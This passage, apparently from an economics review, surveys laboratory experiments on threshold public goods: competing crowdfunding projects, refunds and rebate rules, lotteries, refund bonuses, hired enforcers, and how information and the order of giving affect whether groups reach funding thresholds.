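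A project needed 132 of the group's 220 tokens, so a group could fund only one. If the project reached its threshold, it paid every member 1 point for each token it had received plus a bonus, normally 30 points. Otherwise the contributions were lost. Each token beyond the threshold still brought the group 4 points, compared with 2 if kept, so losses came from failed projects and from tokens that players kept, not from excess contributions.

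| Projects on offer | Average contribution per player | Rounds in which a project succeeded | Average earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 37.4 | 81% | 189 |
| Four identical projects | 28.3 | 48% | 143 |
| Four, one with a higher bonus | 36.2 | 81% | 188 |
| Four identical, one suggested at random | 30.2 | 63% | 166 |
| Four, one with a lower bonus | 27.2 | 38% | 130 |

Adding three identical projects reduced contributions by about a quarter and successes by two fifths. In the first round, nine of the twelve groups with one project reached the threshold, while none of the twelve groups with four identical projects did. Giving nothing was about four times as common with four identical projects as with one, and those who gave often spread their tokens over several projects. Over the whole game, a third of the players facing four identical projects earned less than the 110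 points per round they would have had by never contributing, compared with a tenth of those facing one.

A project that is clearly better than the others removes the problem. When one project paid a bonus of 30 points and the other three paid 20, players put nearly all of their contributions into the better one and did as well as groups with a single project.

Drawing attention to a project without making it better helped less. In one treatment, the computer suggested one of the four identical projects at random. Players directed nearly all their contributions to it, but gave less overall than groups with a single project. They succeeded 63% of the time, which is between the rates for one project and for four identical projects without a suggestion, and not significantly different from either. The benefit was clearest in the first round, when seven of the twelve groups succeeded.

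Standing out was not enough for a project to attract a group's contributions when the other projects offered a larger bonus. In the last treatment, one project paid a bonus of 30 points and the other three paid 40. With equal shares, each player could have earned 206 points per round if the group had coordinated on the 30-point project, or 216 on one of the others. Groups tried for the extra 10 points, but they spread their contributions over the three better projects and earned only 130 points on average.

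Extra tokens did not solve the problem either. Corazzini and colleagues gave some groups four times as many tokens, enough to fund all four identical projects. These groups funded at least one project in 77% of rounds but all four in only 24%. They contributed 44% of their tokens, compared with 68% in groups with one project.

Supporting the wrong project was especially costly because contributions were not refunded, whereas crowdfunding sites usually return pledges when a project fails. Corazzini and colleagues expect that donors would keep trying for longer if they could get refunds, but that the general effects would be the same.

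### Following the wealthiest member

When projects favour different group members, one member can make a project stand out. Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues, in *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, ran an online experiment with 240 participants in groups of four, using the same threshold of 132 tokens and 12 rounds. In the main treatment, players had 34, 48, 62 or 76 tokens per round. Each had a different favourite project, which paid that player a bonus of 39 points and everyone else 27. Players could see one another's endowments and favourites.

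Groups tended to fund the project that the wealthiest member preferred. They moved towards it from the earliest rounds, even when that member was not the largest contributor at first. In groups with equal endowments, players had no such signal and tended to support whichever project had attracted the most contributions early on.

According to the authors, each player supports the wealthiest member's favourite project because they expect the others to do so too. Players also have a practical reason to care what that member wants, since the other three would have to contribute 92% of their tokens to reach the threshold if the wealthiest gave nothing. The experiment does not fully separate these explanations, because the wealthiest member was always the one whose support mattered most.

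Wealthier players contributed more, and so did players who received a larger bonus from the successful project. These differences offset most of the inequality in endowments and benefits, so the poorer members were not simply paying for the rich member's choice. All members were also normally better off funding someone else's favourite than funding nothing, because the two bonuses differed by only 12 points.

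### The pooled evidence

In *Focal points in multiple threshold public goods games*, Corazzini and Marini (2022) combined the two experiments on competing projects with two others from the same research programme. The pooled data contain 15,936 decisions by 1,328 participants in 332 groups of four, who each played 12 rounds.

More projects led to lower contributions, fewer successes and lower earnings, with most of the decline coming from the first additional projects. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that going from one project to four reduces the success rate by about 33 percentage points, the same as in the Bologna experiment, while going from four to eight reduces it by only about 4 more.

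With several projects, the success rate rose until about the seventh round and then declined, although contributions fell throughout. With one project, the success rate declined along with contributions. Players facing several projects apparently learned which one the others supported, which raised the success rate until the usual decline in giving outweighed this effect.

Coordination improved most when one project was better than the rest, which raised success by an estimated 27.5 percentage points. Pooling adds little independent support for this result, because the estimate still relies on the same twelve groups from Bologna. Random suggestions had no statistically clear effect once the analysis accounted for the groups that could afford every project.

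Corazzini and Marini also conclude that effective focal points work without increasing contributions. This is doubtful for the single better project, which they estimate raised contributions by about 17% of a player's endowment. The estimate is not statistically significant, but it is close to the difference between the Bologna treatments with and without a better project.

Unequal endowments seem to have helped groups in these games, raising the success rate by about 13 percentage points, although the evidence is weak. Wang and colleagues found the opposite in games with a single project, where inequality only added disagreement about how to share the cost. With several projects, inequality may also give players a way to choose among them.

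Two of the pooled experiments let players give tokens to an intermediary, a group member whom the computer chose at random each round. The intermediary then decided which projects to support, much as an umbrella charity does. The effect on success depended on how many of the tokens the intermediary had to pass on. Success rose by 24 points when the intermediary had to pass on 80% and by 16 points when they had to pass on everything. Requiring 20% made no clear difference, and with no requirement success was, if anything, lower than without an intermediary.

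In some groups, the intermediary also had to pay fixed running costs. People in these groups transferred less money, and success fell by an estimated 19 points. The pooled estimates imply that ordinary donors in these groups earned less than they would have without an intermediary, however much the intermediary had to pass on. In groups without running costs, the estimates imply that donors earned more with an intermediary than without one if the intermediary had to pass on at least about half of what they gave.

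## Experiments on refunds, rebates and other payment rules

The organiser of a shared project can let members choose how much to give and change only what happens to the money afterwards. Some organisers offer refunds or rebates, promise contributors a bonus if the project fails, or fine members who give too little. Each of these rules changes how much a player loses by giving a token too many or too few, so it can raise contributions without raising social welfare.

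### Refunds and the cost of a failure

A refund reduces the loss from each failure. In the four-player example, a group that collects 19 tokens loses 39 without a refund but only 20 with a full one, because members get their tokens back. With a full refund, a group that fails loses the same amount as one in which nobody gives, however close it came to the threshold. Cadsby and Maynes's groups also failed less often with a refund.

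An organiser can refund only money that has not been spent. The neighbours who spent 1,900 euros on a survey and a deposit could get a refund only if somebody else covered those expenses, which would shift the loss to that person without reducing it.

Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker tested the money-back guarantee in 1989 as a remedy for free riding. In their game, each token beyond the threshold still earned the group 1.2, so contributions above the threshold were not wasted. Their groups rarely hit the threshold exactly, and Marks and Croson (1998), in *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good*, put the rate at 3% for the sessions with a medium threshold. In Bagnoli and McKee's experiment, which discarded any excess, groups of five hit the threshold exactly 54% of the time.

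The two experiments also differed in group size, earnings and instructions. Marks and Croson suspected that how excess contributions were handled mattered most, and designed an experiment to test this.

### Three uses for the excess

Experiments have compared three rules for handling contributions above the threshold. The organiser can waste the excess, return it to contributors in proportion to what they gave, or spend it on enlarging the public good, as when a power company plants trees with the surplus from a clean-energy appeal.

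Suppose three players in the example have given 5 tokens each and the fourth gives 6 instead of 5. Under the proportional rebate, each player ends up paying the same share of the 20-token cost as his or her share of the total contributions. The fourth player pays 6/21 of 20, or 5.71 tokens, and each of the others pays 4.76. If the group enlarges the good instead, suppose each surplus token brings every member half a token's worth of extra benefit. The sixth token then has these effects:

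| Use of the excess | Fourth player | Other three together | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Proportional rebate | −0.71 | +0.71 | 0 |
| Enlarges the good | −0.50 | +1.50 | +1 |

A player who gives a token beyond the threshold loses something under all three rules, so contributions that exactly meet the threshold remain equilibria and those that exceed it do not. But a rebate or a larger good reduces this loss, which makes it more attractive to give an extra token as insurance against falling short. For a player who has a full refund and expects the others to give about 15 tokens, with the same spread as before, giving 6 is the best choice under every rule. Its advantage over giving 5 is 0.1 tokens when the excess is wasted, 0.3 with a proportional rebate and 0.45 when the excess enlarges the good.

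Marks and Croson ran four groups of five under each rule, for 25 rounds. Each player had 55 tokens per round, the threshold was 125 and the good was worth 50 to each player. All groups played with a full refund if contributions fell short of the threshold. Under the rule that used excess contributions to enlarge the good, each surplus token was worth 0.4 tokens to every member, or 2 to the group.

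| Use of the excess | Average total | Standard deviation | Success rate | Exact provision | Players giving the equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted | 124.5 | 4.0 | 63% | 34% | 51% |
| Proportional rebate | 124.9 | 12.7 | 59% | 7% | 28% |
| Enlarges the good | 138.2 | 25.9 | 69% | 3% | 7% |

Using excess contributions to enlarge the good raised contributions by about 14 tokens, a statistically clear difference. The success rates were too close to distinguish with so few groups. The rules differed most in how much totals varied. Totals stayed within a few tokens of the threshold when the excess was wasted, but swung widely from round to round when it enlarged the good, so the higher average did little to prevent shortfalls.

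Marks and Croson suggest, after the fact, that some players give a lot when they lose little on surplus tokens. The others see the high total and cut back sharply, so the next round may fall short. Marks and Croson also simulated players who learn to repeat whatever has paid well, and the three rules had the same ranking by variability in the simulations as in the experiment.

### Whether welfare rose

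Marks and Croson do not calculate welfare, but their figures allow an estimate. With the refund, a failed round cost a group 125 tokens under every rule. Averaged over all rounds, the loss from failure was therefore about 46 tokens when the excess was wasted, 51 with the proportional rebate and 39 when the excess enlarged the good. These differences come from the success rates, so they could also be due to chance.

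In the groups that wasted their surplus, totals varied so little that the average excess cannot have been more than about 2 tokens per round, so the proportional rebate could save at most that much. The rebate made exact provision much rarer, which did no harm in itself because members got the excess back. But it had no measurable effect on the failures to reach the threshold, which caused nearly all of the loss.

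Enlarging the good raised welfare. The reported averages imply an excess of between 13 and 21 tokens per round, and each of those tokens was worth 1 more to the group than it cost. That gain depends on the value the experimenters assigned to the extension. In the four-player example, a surplus token must be worth at least a quarter of a token to each player to cover its cost. Surplus spent on something contributors don't value is wasted, even if the organiser calls it an extension of the good. Marks and Croson advise policy makers to enlarge the good whenever possible, since success is as frequent and contributions are higher, but this is good advice only where the extension is worth its cost.

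### Lotteries for the excess

An organiser can also distribute the excess by lottery. Spencer, Swallow and colleagues (2008), in *Rebate Rules in Threshold Public Good Provision*, compared the proportional rebate with two kinds of lottery. In a winner-take-all lottery, one person receives the whole excess. In a random full rebate, the organiser draws names and returns each drawn person's contribution until the excess runs out. If all four players in the example give 7 tokens, the excess is 8. The proportional rebate returns 2 tokens to each player. The winner-take-all lottery gives all 8 to one player, who receives more than they contributed. The random full rebate returns 7 to the first person drawn and 1 to the second.

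In the experiment, 270 students at the University of Central Florida each made a single decision. They were in six groups of 45, one for each rule. Each student had $6, and the good was worth between $1.50 and $4.50 to each of them and $135 to the group as a whole. Students did not know the threshold, which the experimenters drew at random. The thresholds drawn were between $41 and $48. All groups had a full refund.

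| Rule | Total contributed | Share of the good's total value |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional rebate | $133 | 99% |
| Winner-take-all, chances in proportion to contributions | $188 | 139% |
| Winner-take-all, equal chances for all contributors | $178 | 132% |
| Winner-take-all, equal chances for all members | $121 | 90% |
| Random full rebate, equal chances for all contributors | $146 | 108% |
| Random full rebate, chances in proportion to contributions | $180 | 133% |

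All six groups funded the good and collected about three to four times its cost. For any given set of contributions, a player's expected rebate is the same under the first two rules in the table, but students gave 41% more when they could win the whole excess. When people who gave nothing could win too, the extra giving disappeared.

The additional money did not improve welfare. The group got every dollar of excess back, so each group gained the good's value minus its cost, whether it had collected $121 or $188. The lotteries only changed who ended up with the money. They would have been harmful with a more expensive project, a danger Spencer and colleagues warn of. Students did not know the threshold, so they would presumably have given the same amounts if it had been $160. Three of the lotteries would then have funded a project worth only $135, leaving the group $25 worse off than without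 it.

Under most of these rules, contributions are also a weaker measure of how much people value the good, which matters to economists who use donations for this purpose. With a proportional rebate, a student who valued the good a dollar more gave about 77 cents more on average. In four of the five lotteries, contributions had no reliable connection to how much students valued the good.

The experiment is weak evidence about how often the rules fail, because only one group played under each rule and the threshold was about a third of the good's value. Six successes in such easy conditions do not show how often the rules would work when there is less money to spare.

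*Introducing the bid-cap rule* (Gerstmeier, Oezcelik and Tolksdorf, 2023) tests a newer rule that makes extra pledges cheaper than the proportional rebate does. Everyone pays their pledge up to a cap, which the organiser sets afterwards so that payments add up exactly to the threshold. If four players pledge 8, 7, 5 and 4 tokens toward a threshold of 20, the cap is 5.5, and they pay 5.5, 5.5, 5 and 4. The player who pledged 8 could have pledged 10 and paid no more. In the experiment, both the cap and the proportional rebate raised pledges. However, the setting was crowdfunding in which only people who pledged a minimum amount received the reward, so the temptation to let others pay was weaker than with a public good.

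### Paying contributors when the project fails

Refunds leave contributors to a failed project no worse off than people who gave nothing. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed making them better off, with what he called a dominant assurance contract. Suppose an organiser asks each of the four players for exactly 5 tokens and goes ahead only if all four accept. If anyone refuses, the organiser returns the money and pays a bonus of 1 token to everyone who accepted. A player's final tokens are then:

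| | The other three all accept | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 11 |
| Refuse | 10 | 10 |

Accepting is better in both columns, so it is a dominant strategy, and players don't need to guess what the others will do. If everyone accepts, the organiser never pays the bonus. In the Marginal Revolution blog post *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok presents the contract as a challenge to Paul Samuelson's 1954 conclusion that no decentralised pricing system could determine the best level of public goods.

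The contract is this simple only if the players are alike and the project needs all of them. If three acceptances were enough, a player who expected the other three to accept would refuse and end with 20 tokens instead of 15. The bonus removes the fear of failure, but it does not remove players' temptation to let others pay when the project can succeed without them.

Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, adapted refund bonuses to contributions of any size. The organiser announces a bonus pool *B*. If the group misses the threshold, contributors get their money back and divide the pool in proportion to what they offered. Falling short is then never an equilibrium, because someone can always gain by offering more, either to get a larger share of the pool or to complete the project.

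The bonus also limits how unequal the exact divisions can be. Suppose the total equals *T* and a player who values the good at *v* is giving *c*. By staying put, the player gains *v* − *c*. By giving slightly less, the player sinks the project and collects a share *c*/*T* of the pool. Staying put is the better choice only if *v* − *c* is at least *Bc*/*T*, which means:

*c* ≤ *vT*/(*T* + *B*)

Chandra, Gujar and Narahari (2016), in *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects*, restate Zubrickas's theorem in this form and add the other condition, that the pool must not exceed the good's total value minus its cost. In the four-player example, this limit is 20 tokens. In whole tokens, the pool has the following effect:

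| Bonus pool | Most that a player will pay | Equilibria with exact provision | Equilibria in which the project fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (refund only) | 10 | 891 | 1,160 |
| 4 | 8 | 375 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 35 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

With a pool of 20, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute an equal share. With a larger pool there is no equilibrium, because the players would earn more by falling just short of the threshold and dividing the pool than by getting the good. In theory the organiser will not have to pay, but if the players miss the threshold, an organiser who offered a pool of 20 loses as much as the project costs.

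People may also delay contributing when they can watch the total grow, as on a crowdfunding site. Damle, Moti and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding*, point out that a bonus that depends only on the amount contributed gives nobody a reason to contribute before the deadline. Everyone waits to see whether the project will succeed without them, and then all must contribute in the last moments. Damle and colleagues call this a race condition and propose bonuses that are smaller for later contributions.

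### Laboratory crowdfunding

*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reports the first laboratory test of refund bonuses, in which players chose at the same time. Participants responded to the bonuses broadly as the theory predicts, with systematic deviations of the kind that occur when people usually, but not always, pick the better option.

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, then ran an experiment that more closely resembled a crowdfunding site. Groups of ten students at Purdue University had two minutes to pledge money to projects with a threshold of 300 experimental dollars. Each project was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, and about 600 to the group as a whole. Students could pledge several times, could not withdraw a pledge, and saw every pledge on their screens. Any money pledged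 above the threshold was wasted.

All campaigns refunded pledges in full if they failed. Some also paid a bonus of 20% of the refunded pledge, either on all pledges or only on those made in the first minute. Cason and colleagues report the average share of the possible net benefit that groups obtained. The gap between this share and the funding rate is the loss from excess contributions.

| Bonus if the campaign fails | Campaigns funded | Net benefit lost to failure | Net benefit lost to excess | Average bonus paid per campaign |
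|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 56.5% | 1.1% | 0 |
| 20%, at any time | 60.5% | 39.5% | 3.0% | 21.4 |
| 20%, first minute only | 67.0% | 33.0% | 3.8% | 12.8 |

Both kinds of bonus raised the funding rate, and welfare rose with it. Losses from excess contributions increased slightly, partly because more campaigns raised enough to have an excess, but the gain from fewer failures was many times larger. The difference between the two bonuses could be due to chance.

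Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly rarely recovered. Students who saw little early giving were less likely to pledge in the second minute, and failed campaigns ended 86 dollars short on average. With a bonus available at any time, failed campaigns came within 29 dollars of the target, but groups tended to pledge late, much as Damle and colleagues' theory suggests. The experimenters recorded when a single student could first profit by paying the whole remaining amount. Half of the campaigns that reached this point did so only in the last ten seconds or so, whereas with the early bonus half did so within 58 seconds. By half-time, campaigns with the early bonus had raised 234 dollars on average, compared with about 165 for the others.

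Bonuses transfer money from the organiser to contributors, so they do not reduce total welfare, but an organiser who expects to lose money will not offer them. Cason and colleagues calculated what the organiser would earn by setting the target above the true cost and keeping the difference. With a margin of 10% over the cost, the organiser would earn 16.4 dollars per campaign with the early bonus and 15.4 with no bonus, which is practically the same. With a 20% margin, the figures are 31.8 and 25.4. At both margins, a bonus available at any time would earn the organiser less than no bonus. Contributors pay the margin, so the arrangement raises total welfare only through the additional successful campaigns.

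Smaller bonuses worked less well. Cutting the early bonus from 20% to 10% lowered the funding rate to 49%. Four schemes that paid a fixed sum to people who pledged at least a certain amount had funding rates between 48% and 63%.

The effect of the bonuses is hard to isolate because students always chose between two projects with different rules, so campaigns without a bonus competed with campaigns that had one. Students were also more likely to make their first pledge to a project with an early bonus. Part of the difference between projects with and without a bonus may therefore reflect money that moved from one to the other. Cason and colleagues controlled for the rival project's rule and value and usually found no significant effect, but a comparison with pairs of projects that both lacked a bonus would isolate the effect better.

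The conference paper *Threshold Implementation with Refund Bonuses in Decentralized Financial Markets* reports an experiment in which fundraisers chose whether to offer a refund bonus. Fundraisers with high-quality projects offered one more often, since they were less likely to have to pay it, and investors contributed more often when they saw one. A bonus is an imperfect signal of quality, because fundraisers with poor projects have an incentive to offer one too. Every project in the experiment was worth more than it cost, so the results do not show whether bonuses would also help fund projects worth less than they cost.

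Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas have since used bonuses on a different threshold problem, in which a developer who needs several neighbouring plots can fail to get them because some owners hold out for a higher price. In their experiment, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), owners who agreed to sell received a bonus if too few others agreed, and this eased the holdout problem.

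### A hired enforcer

A group can also fine people who don't offer to pay, instead of giving bonuses to those who do. *The Hired Gun Mechanism* (Andreoni and Gee, 2011) describes a cheap way of fining, modelled on small organisations that leave enforcement to one person, such as a building superintendent or a team captain. The enforcer fines only the member who complies least, and only enough that this member would have been better off as the second-least compliant. Nobody then wants to comply least, so everybody moves up to the required standard and the enforcer rarely has to fine anyone.

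Andreoni and Gee (2014) tested two versions of third-party fines in the threshold game in *Gunning for efficiency with third party enforcement in threshold public goods*. When the fines removed only the inefficient equilibria, groups did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant. When the fines left only one equilibrium, which met the threshold, all participants were playing it after one round.

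The four-player example shows why the two versions could differ so much. Fines that rule out failure still leave the group to coordinate on one of 891 ways to divide the cost. Suppose instead that the enforcer announces a standard of 5 tokens each, and the players give 8, 6, 4 and 2. The player who gives 2 saves 2 tokens compared with the next-lowest contributor, but a fine of 3 on the lowest contributor exceeds that saving. Whoever is lowest then has the same incentive to give more, until everyone gives at least 5. Nobody has a reason to give more than 5, so the group ends up with no shortfall or excess and loses no welfare apart from the cost of the enforcer.

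Andreoni and Gee's result suggests that combining a named amount with a penalty works faster than Grund and Monschau's unenforced lists or Alberti and Cartwright's rule that everyone must agree. However, the three experiments differed in too many other ways to compare them directly.

People may also be willing to pay for such an enforcer. In *Gun For Hire* (Andreoni and Gee, 2011), a public goods experiment without this threshold problem, participants paid to hire an enforcer more than 70% of the time, and welfare rose by 15% to 40%. Most of the gain came from a fall in the costly punishments that members imposed on one another.

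Andreoni and Gee list four requirements: the group must have a plan for providing the good, measure contributions, be able to fine its members, and agree on what each should give. A residents' association with fixed shares and late fees can meet all four. A charity that appeals to strangers cannot fine anyone, and its donors seldom agree on what each should give.

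## Experiments on what contributors know about each other and the project

An enforcer like Andreoni and Gee's can fine the least generous member only if somebody records what each person gave. Most groups that share a cost know much less about their members. A resident deciding how much to give for the lane may not know how much the neighbours value a smooth surface, what they have already given, or how much of the 2,000 euros is still missing. Experimenters have varied each of these separately, with quite different results.

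### What the good is worth to the others

Bagnoli and Lipman suspected that residents may offer too little for a streetlight if they do not know what it is worth to one another. Marks and Croson (1999), in *The Effect of Incomplete Information in a Threshold Public Goods Experiment*, tested this with 75 students at Longwood College in Virginia, who played in fixed groups of five for 25 rounds. Each player had 55 tokens per round, and the threshold was 125. Groups that fell short got a full refund, but contributions above the threshold were lost.

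The good was worth 20, 30, 55, 65 or 80 tokens to a player, depending on which chip the player drew from a can. The values in each group added up to 250 tokens, for a step return of 2. Five groups saw all the values on a screen. Another five knew only their own value and the sum of 250. In these groups, a player with a value of 30 could work out that he or she would receive 12% of the benefit, and that 12% of the cost was 15 tokens. The last five groups knew only their own values.

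| What players knew about the others' values | Success rate | Range across the five groups | Rounds in equilibrium | Loss to failure | Loss to excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value | 48% | 36–68% | 4% | 65 | 3 |
| Only the sum | 56% | 32–76% | 5% | 55 | 4 |
| Nothing | 54% | 44–76% | 6% | 57 | 3 |

The losses are in tokens per round for the whole group, out of a possible gain of 125. The loss to excess is an estimate based on Marks and Croson's figures. Group totals differed from the threshold of 125 by 6 to 8 tokens on average, and the average total was just under 125, so a little less than half of that difference was excess.

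None of the differences between the three conditions is statistically significant, and the experiment did not bear out Bagnoli and Lipman's fear. With five groups per condition, though, it could reliably detect only differences in success rates of about 30 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Rondeau, Schulze and Poe examined the same question with larger groups of students who valued the good differently. Their 1999 paper, *Voluntary Revelation of the Demand for Public Goods Using a Provision Point Mechanism*, reports similar results whatever the students knew about one another.

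Differences in how much players value the good seem to matter much more than whether players know about them. In Marks and Croson's earlier experiment on rebates, the groups whose excess contributions were lost had the same size, endowments, threshold, refund and total value as the 1999 groups, but the good was worth 50 tokens to every player. They hit the threshold exactly in 34% of rounds, while the 1999 groups were in equilibrium in about 5%. The 1999 count is slightly stricter because it leaves out rounds in which the total was exact but somebody contributed more than the good was worth to them.

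The equal share explains much of the gap. It is 25 tokens in both experiments, so a player who values the good at 20 loses by giving it. Shares in proportion to value would be 10, 15, 27.5, 32.5 and 40, but players can only give whole tokens. If the three players with the highest values give 25 each and the other two give their proportional shares, the group collects 100 and fails. If the top three give their proportional shares, the player with a value of 30 gives 25 and the player with a value of 20 gives all 20, the group overshoots with 145. Even players who can see every value have to guess which idea of fairness the others are using.

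In a 1996 draft, Marks and Croson also argued that partial knowledge could be harmful. Total contributions moved significantly closer to the threshold over time in the groups that knew every value and in those that knew nothing, but not in the groups that knew only the sum. Their estimates support a milder reading, that the groups that knew the sum improved less because they started closer. In the first round, these groups were about 10 tokens from the threshold, compared with 14 and 13 for the others. By the last round they were about 6.5 tokens away, compared with 7.5 for the groups that knew everything and 4.5 for those that knew nothing. They also had the highest success rate of the three. The abstract of the published paper mentions only the lack of significant differences.

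Knowing each other's endowments can do more harm. Among Alberti and Cartwright's groups with unequal endowments, those that used lists only as messages succeeded far less often when players could see who had which endowment. Players who can identify the rich members may decide that those members should contribute more, and the rich members may disagree.

### What the others have given

Croson and Marks (1998), in *Identifiability of Individual Contributions in a Threshold Public Goods Experiment*, compared three kinds of feedback after each round. Some groups learned only the group's total, others saw a list of individual contributions in random order without names, and the rest saw who had given what.

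Groups that saw only the total and groups that saw names were the most successful. Groups that saw an anonymous list of contributions gave the least and coordinated worst. This is odd, because they could add up the list and so knew more than the groups that saw only the total.

Croson and Marks explain the advantage of names by reputation, arguing that people gave more because the others could see what they gave. They attribute the success of the groups that saw only totals to the members' efforts to coordinate. Neither explanation accounts for why an anonymous list would be worse than no list.

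The four-player example suggests one reason. Suppose three players give 6 tokens each and the fourth gives 2, which meets the threshold of 20. A player who gave 6 and sees only the total knows that the others gave 14, which could be 5, 5 and 4, and so has little to complain about. With the list, the same player sees that somebody gave 2 and ended the round with 18 tokens, while the other three ended with 14 each. If those three cut back to 5 each, the total is 17 and the project fails. Without a refund, social welfare falls from 60 to 23.

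Another experiment supports the idea that people copy those who seem to be doing well. Ritsumeikan University's *Mechanisms to encourage people to cooperate in a social dilemma* describes how the economist Ai Takeuchi and her colleagues gave players in a linear public goods game a quota and penalised those who fell below it. Even with a penalty strong enough to make meeting the quota the best choice, more and more players fell below it. They earned more than the members who complied, although they would have earned more still by complying themselves. Takeuchi suspects that players noticed the higher earnings of those who fell short and wrongly concluded that falling short was the better choice. When a threshold game succeeds, whoever gives least earns most among players who start with the same endowment and value the good equally, so an anonymous list makes free riding look attractive in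 every successful round.

Showing participants a list of individual contributions does not reduce giving in every game. In *Feedback in Voluntary Contribution Mechanisms*, Croson tested Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz's claim that people shirk less in a team when others can detect each member's effort. Average contributions were the same whether participants saw individual contributions or only the team's total. Her experiment had no threshold, so one member's cut reduced the group's earnings only a little. With a threshold, the same cut can lose the group the whole benefit, so anonymous lists may do harm mainly by upsetting a division of contributions that was working.

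The reputation explanation is plausible but harder to confirm. *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* reports a field experiment in Namibia, in which villagers played a single round of the linear game in groups of four, with up to 10 coins each. Some sat with their group and knew who was in it, while others knew only that their three partners were among 11 people nearby. Nobody learned what anyone else gave. Groups that knew their members cooperated less, so knowing one's partners is not enough to raise contributions. If reputation helped Croson and Marks's groups, it probably did so because players could connect an amount with a name.

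Apart from any effect on reputation, names also help players follow each other's contributions from round to round. *The signaling role of feedback in the repeated public goods game* distinguishes two uses of feedback. Players can predict what others will do, and they can signal their own willingness to cooperate through contributions that the others will see. A randomly ordered list without names makes both harder. If the list shows a contribution of 2 tokens in each of two rounds, the others can't tell whether one person is being stubborn or two people are taking turns. Croson and Marks's comparison changed both reputation and the ability to follow a person over time. Giving players permanent numbers would separate the two, because the group could follow player 3 from round to round without knowing who player 3 was.

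A summary of the experiment at Michigan State University advises officials to publish what others in the community have given. The groups that saw only totals did about as well as those that saw names, so the result supports publishing only the total at least as strongly. Doing so also costs less and protects donors' privacy.

### How much is still needed

Players who can see the total contributed so far while they decide know how much is still needed to reach the threshold, whereas a total announced after the round can help them only in later rounds.

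In the earlier example, a player who expects the other three to give between 13 and 17 tokens does best by giving 6 or 7, for an average gain of 3. If the player gives 6, the group loses 5 tokens on average, 3.9 from occasional failure and 1.1 from surplus contributions. If the player could see the others' total first, he or she would add exactly what was missing, between 3 and 7 tokens. The project would then always succeed without wasting tokens, and the player's average gain would rise to 5.

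The calculation leaves out how the other three react. If they know that someone will fill the gap, they have a reason to contribute less. Takeuchi and Seki (2023), in *Overcoming problems of coordination and freeriding*, studied this conflict in a game with several public goods, in which people contribute and receive information over time. Ritsumeikan University's article on Takeuchi's research describes such an experiment, using a disaster as the motivating example. Several areas need volunteers, but each can use only a limited number. Some people may stay at home, and those who come may crowd into one area while another has too few.

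In an experiment with two public goods, cooperation rose when players were told both how much each good required and, in real time, what others had already given. Suppose, for example, that six volunteers choose between two areas that need three people each. If they choose at random, they split evenly only 31% of the time, and on average almost one volunteer is in the wrong place. Knowing that each area needs three people doesn't help if they don't know where the others are, and knowing that one area has three people and the other has two doesn't help if they don't know that three is enough. Volunteers who arrive later and know both numbers can see where to go.

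When the required contribution was small, there were more free riders and cooperation fell sharply. Takeuchi compares this with the bystander effect, in which people help less often when others who could help are present, and with the diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone feels a little less obliged to act.

Some of this can be explained without special psychology. In the earlier five-player all-or-nothing game, players who all behave alike give with probability 0.6 when the project needs three contributors and 0.23 when it needs only one. Fewer contributions are no loss in themselves, since one is now enough. But about 27% of the time nobody gives, and the group loses a project that any member would have been willing to pay for alone.

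A shortfall has different consequences in the two games. A disaster area that needs three volunteers and gets two still benefits from their help, whereas falling short in a threshold game causes a sudden loss. In both games, contributions beyond the requirement are wasted. The free riding that Takeuchi observed would therefore do more damage where there is a true threshold.

### Giving in a fixed order

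When people can see the total and contribute at any time, each can wait for somebody else to reach the threshold. A fixed order determines who must decide last. In the four-player example, suppose the players decide one after another, see the total so far, and contribute only if it leaves them better off. The last player will close any gap of up to 9 tokens. The third player knows this and will also give up to 9. Together they will give 18, so the second player needs to give only 2 and the first can give nothing. Contributions total exactly 20 and social welfare is 60, but the players end with 20, 18, 11 and 11 tokens.

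This prediction depends on the last players accepting a bad deal. Suppose the first three give 2, 5 and 5. The last player can pay the missing 8 tokens and end with 12, or refuse and keep 10. Refusing costs the last player only 2 tokens, but without a refund it costs each of the other three 10. The situation resembles the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject small offers in that game.

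Hans-Theo Normann and Holger Rau tested the two-player case in *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-Level Public Goods* (2015). Second movers often punished first movers who had given less than half of the threshold. Even so, pairs that moved in sequence provided the good more often and earned more than pairs that moved at the same time. When Normann and Rau added a second, higher threshold, players contributed more but did not provide the good more often, and their payoffs fell.

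In *Simultaneous versus Sequential Public Good Provision and the Role of Refunds* (2009), Jennifer Coats, Timothy Gronberg and Brit Grosskopf likewise found that efficiency was higher when players gave in sequence, whichever refund rule applied. A full refund clearly raised efficiency when everyone gave at once, but not when they took turns.

The running total may explain why the refund mattered less. Only the earlier players need a refund as insurance, because the last player can guarantee success by closing the gap. A refund may also make last movers more willing to refuse, because it lets them punish a stingy player while hurting the others less. In the example with gifts of 2, 5 and 5, a refusal with a full refund leaves everyone with 10 tokens. Compared with a successful project, the player who gave 2 loses 8 tokens and each player who gave their share loses 5. Testing this explanation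 would require data on who refused and after which contributions.

### When information cuts excess and when it raises failure

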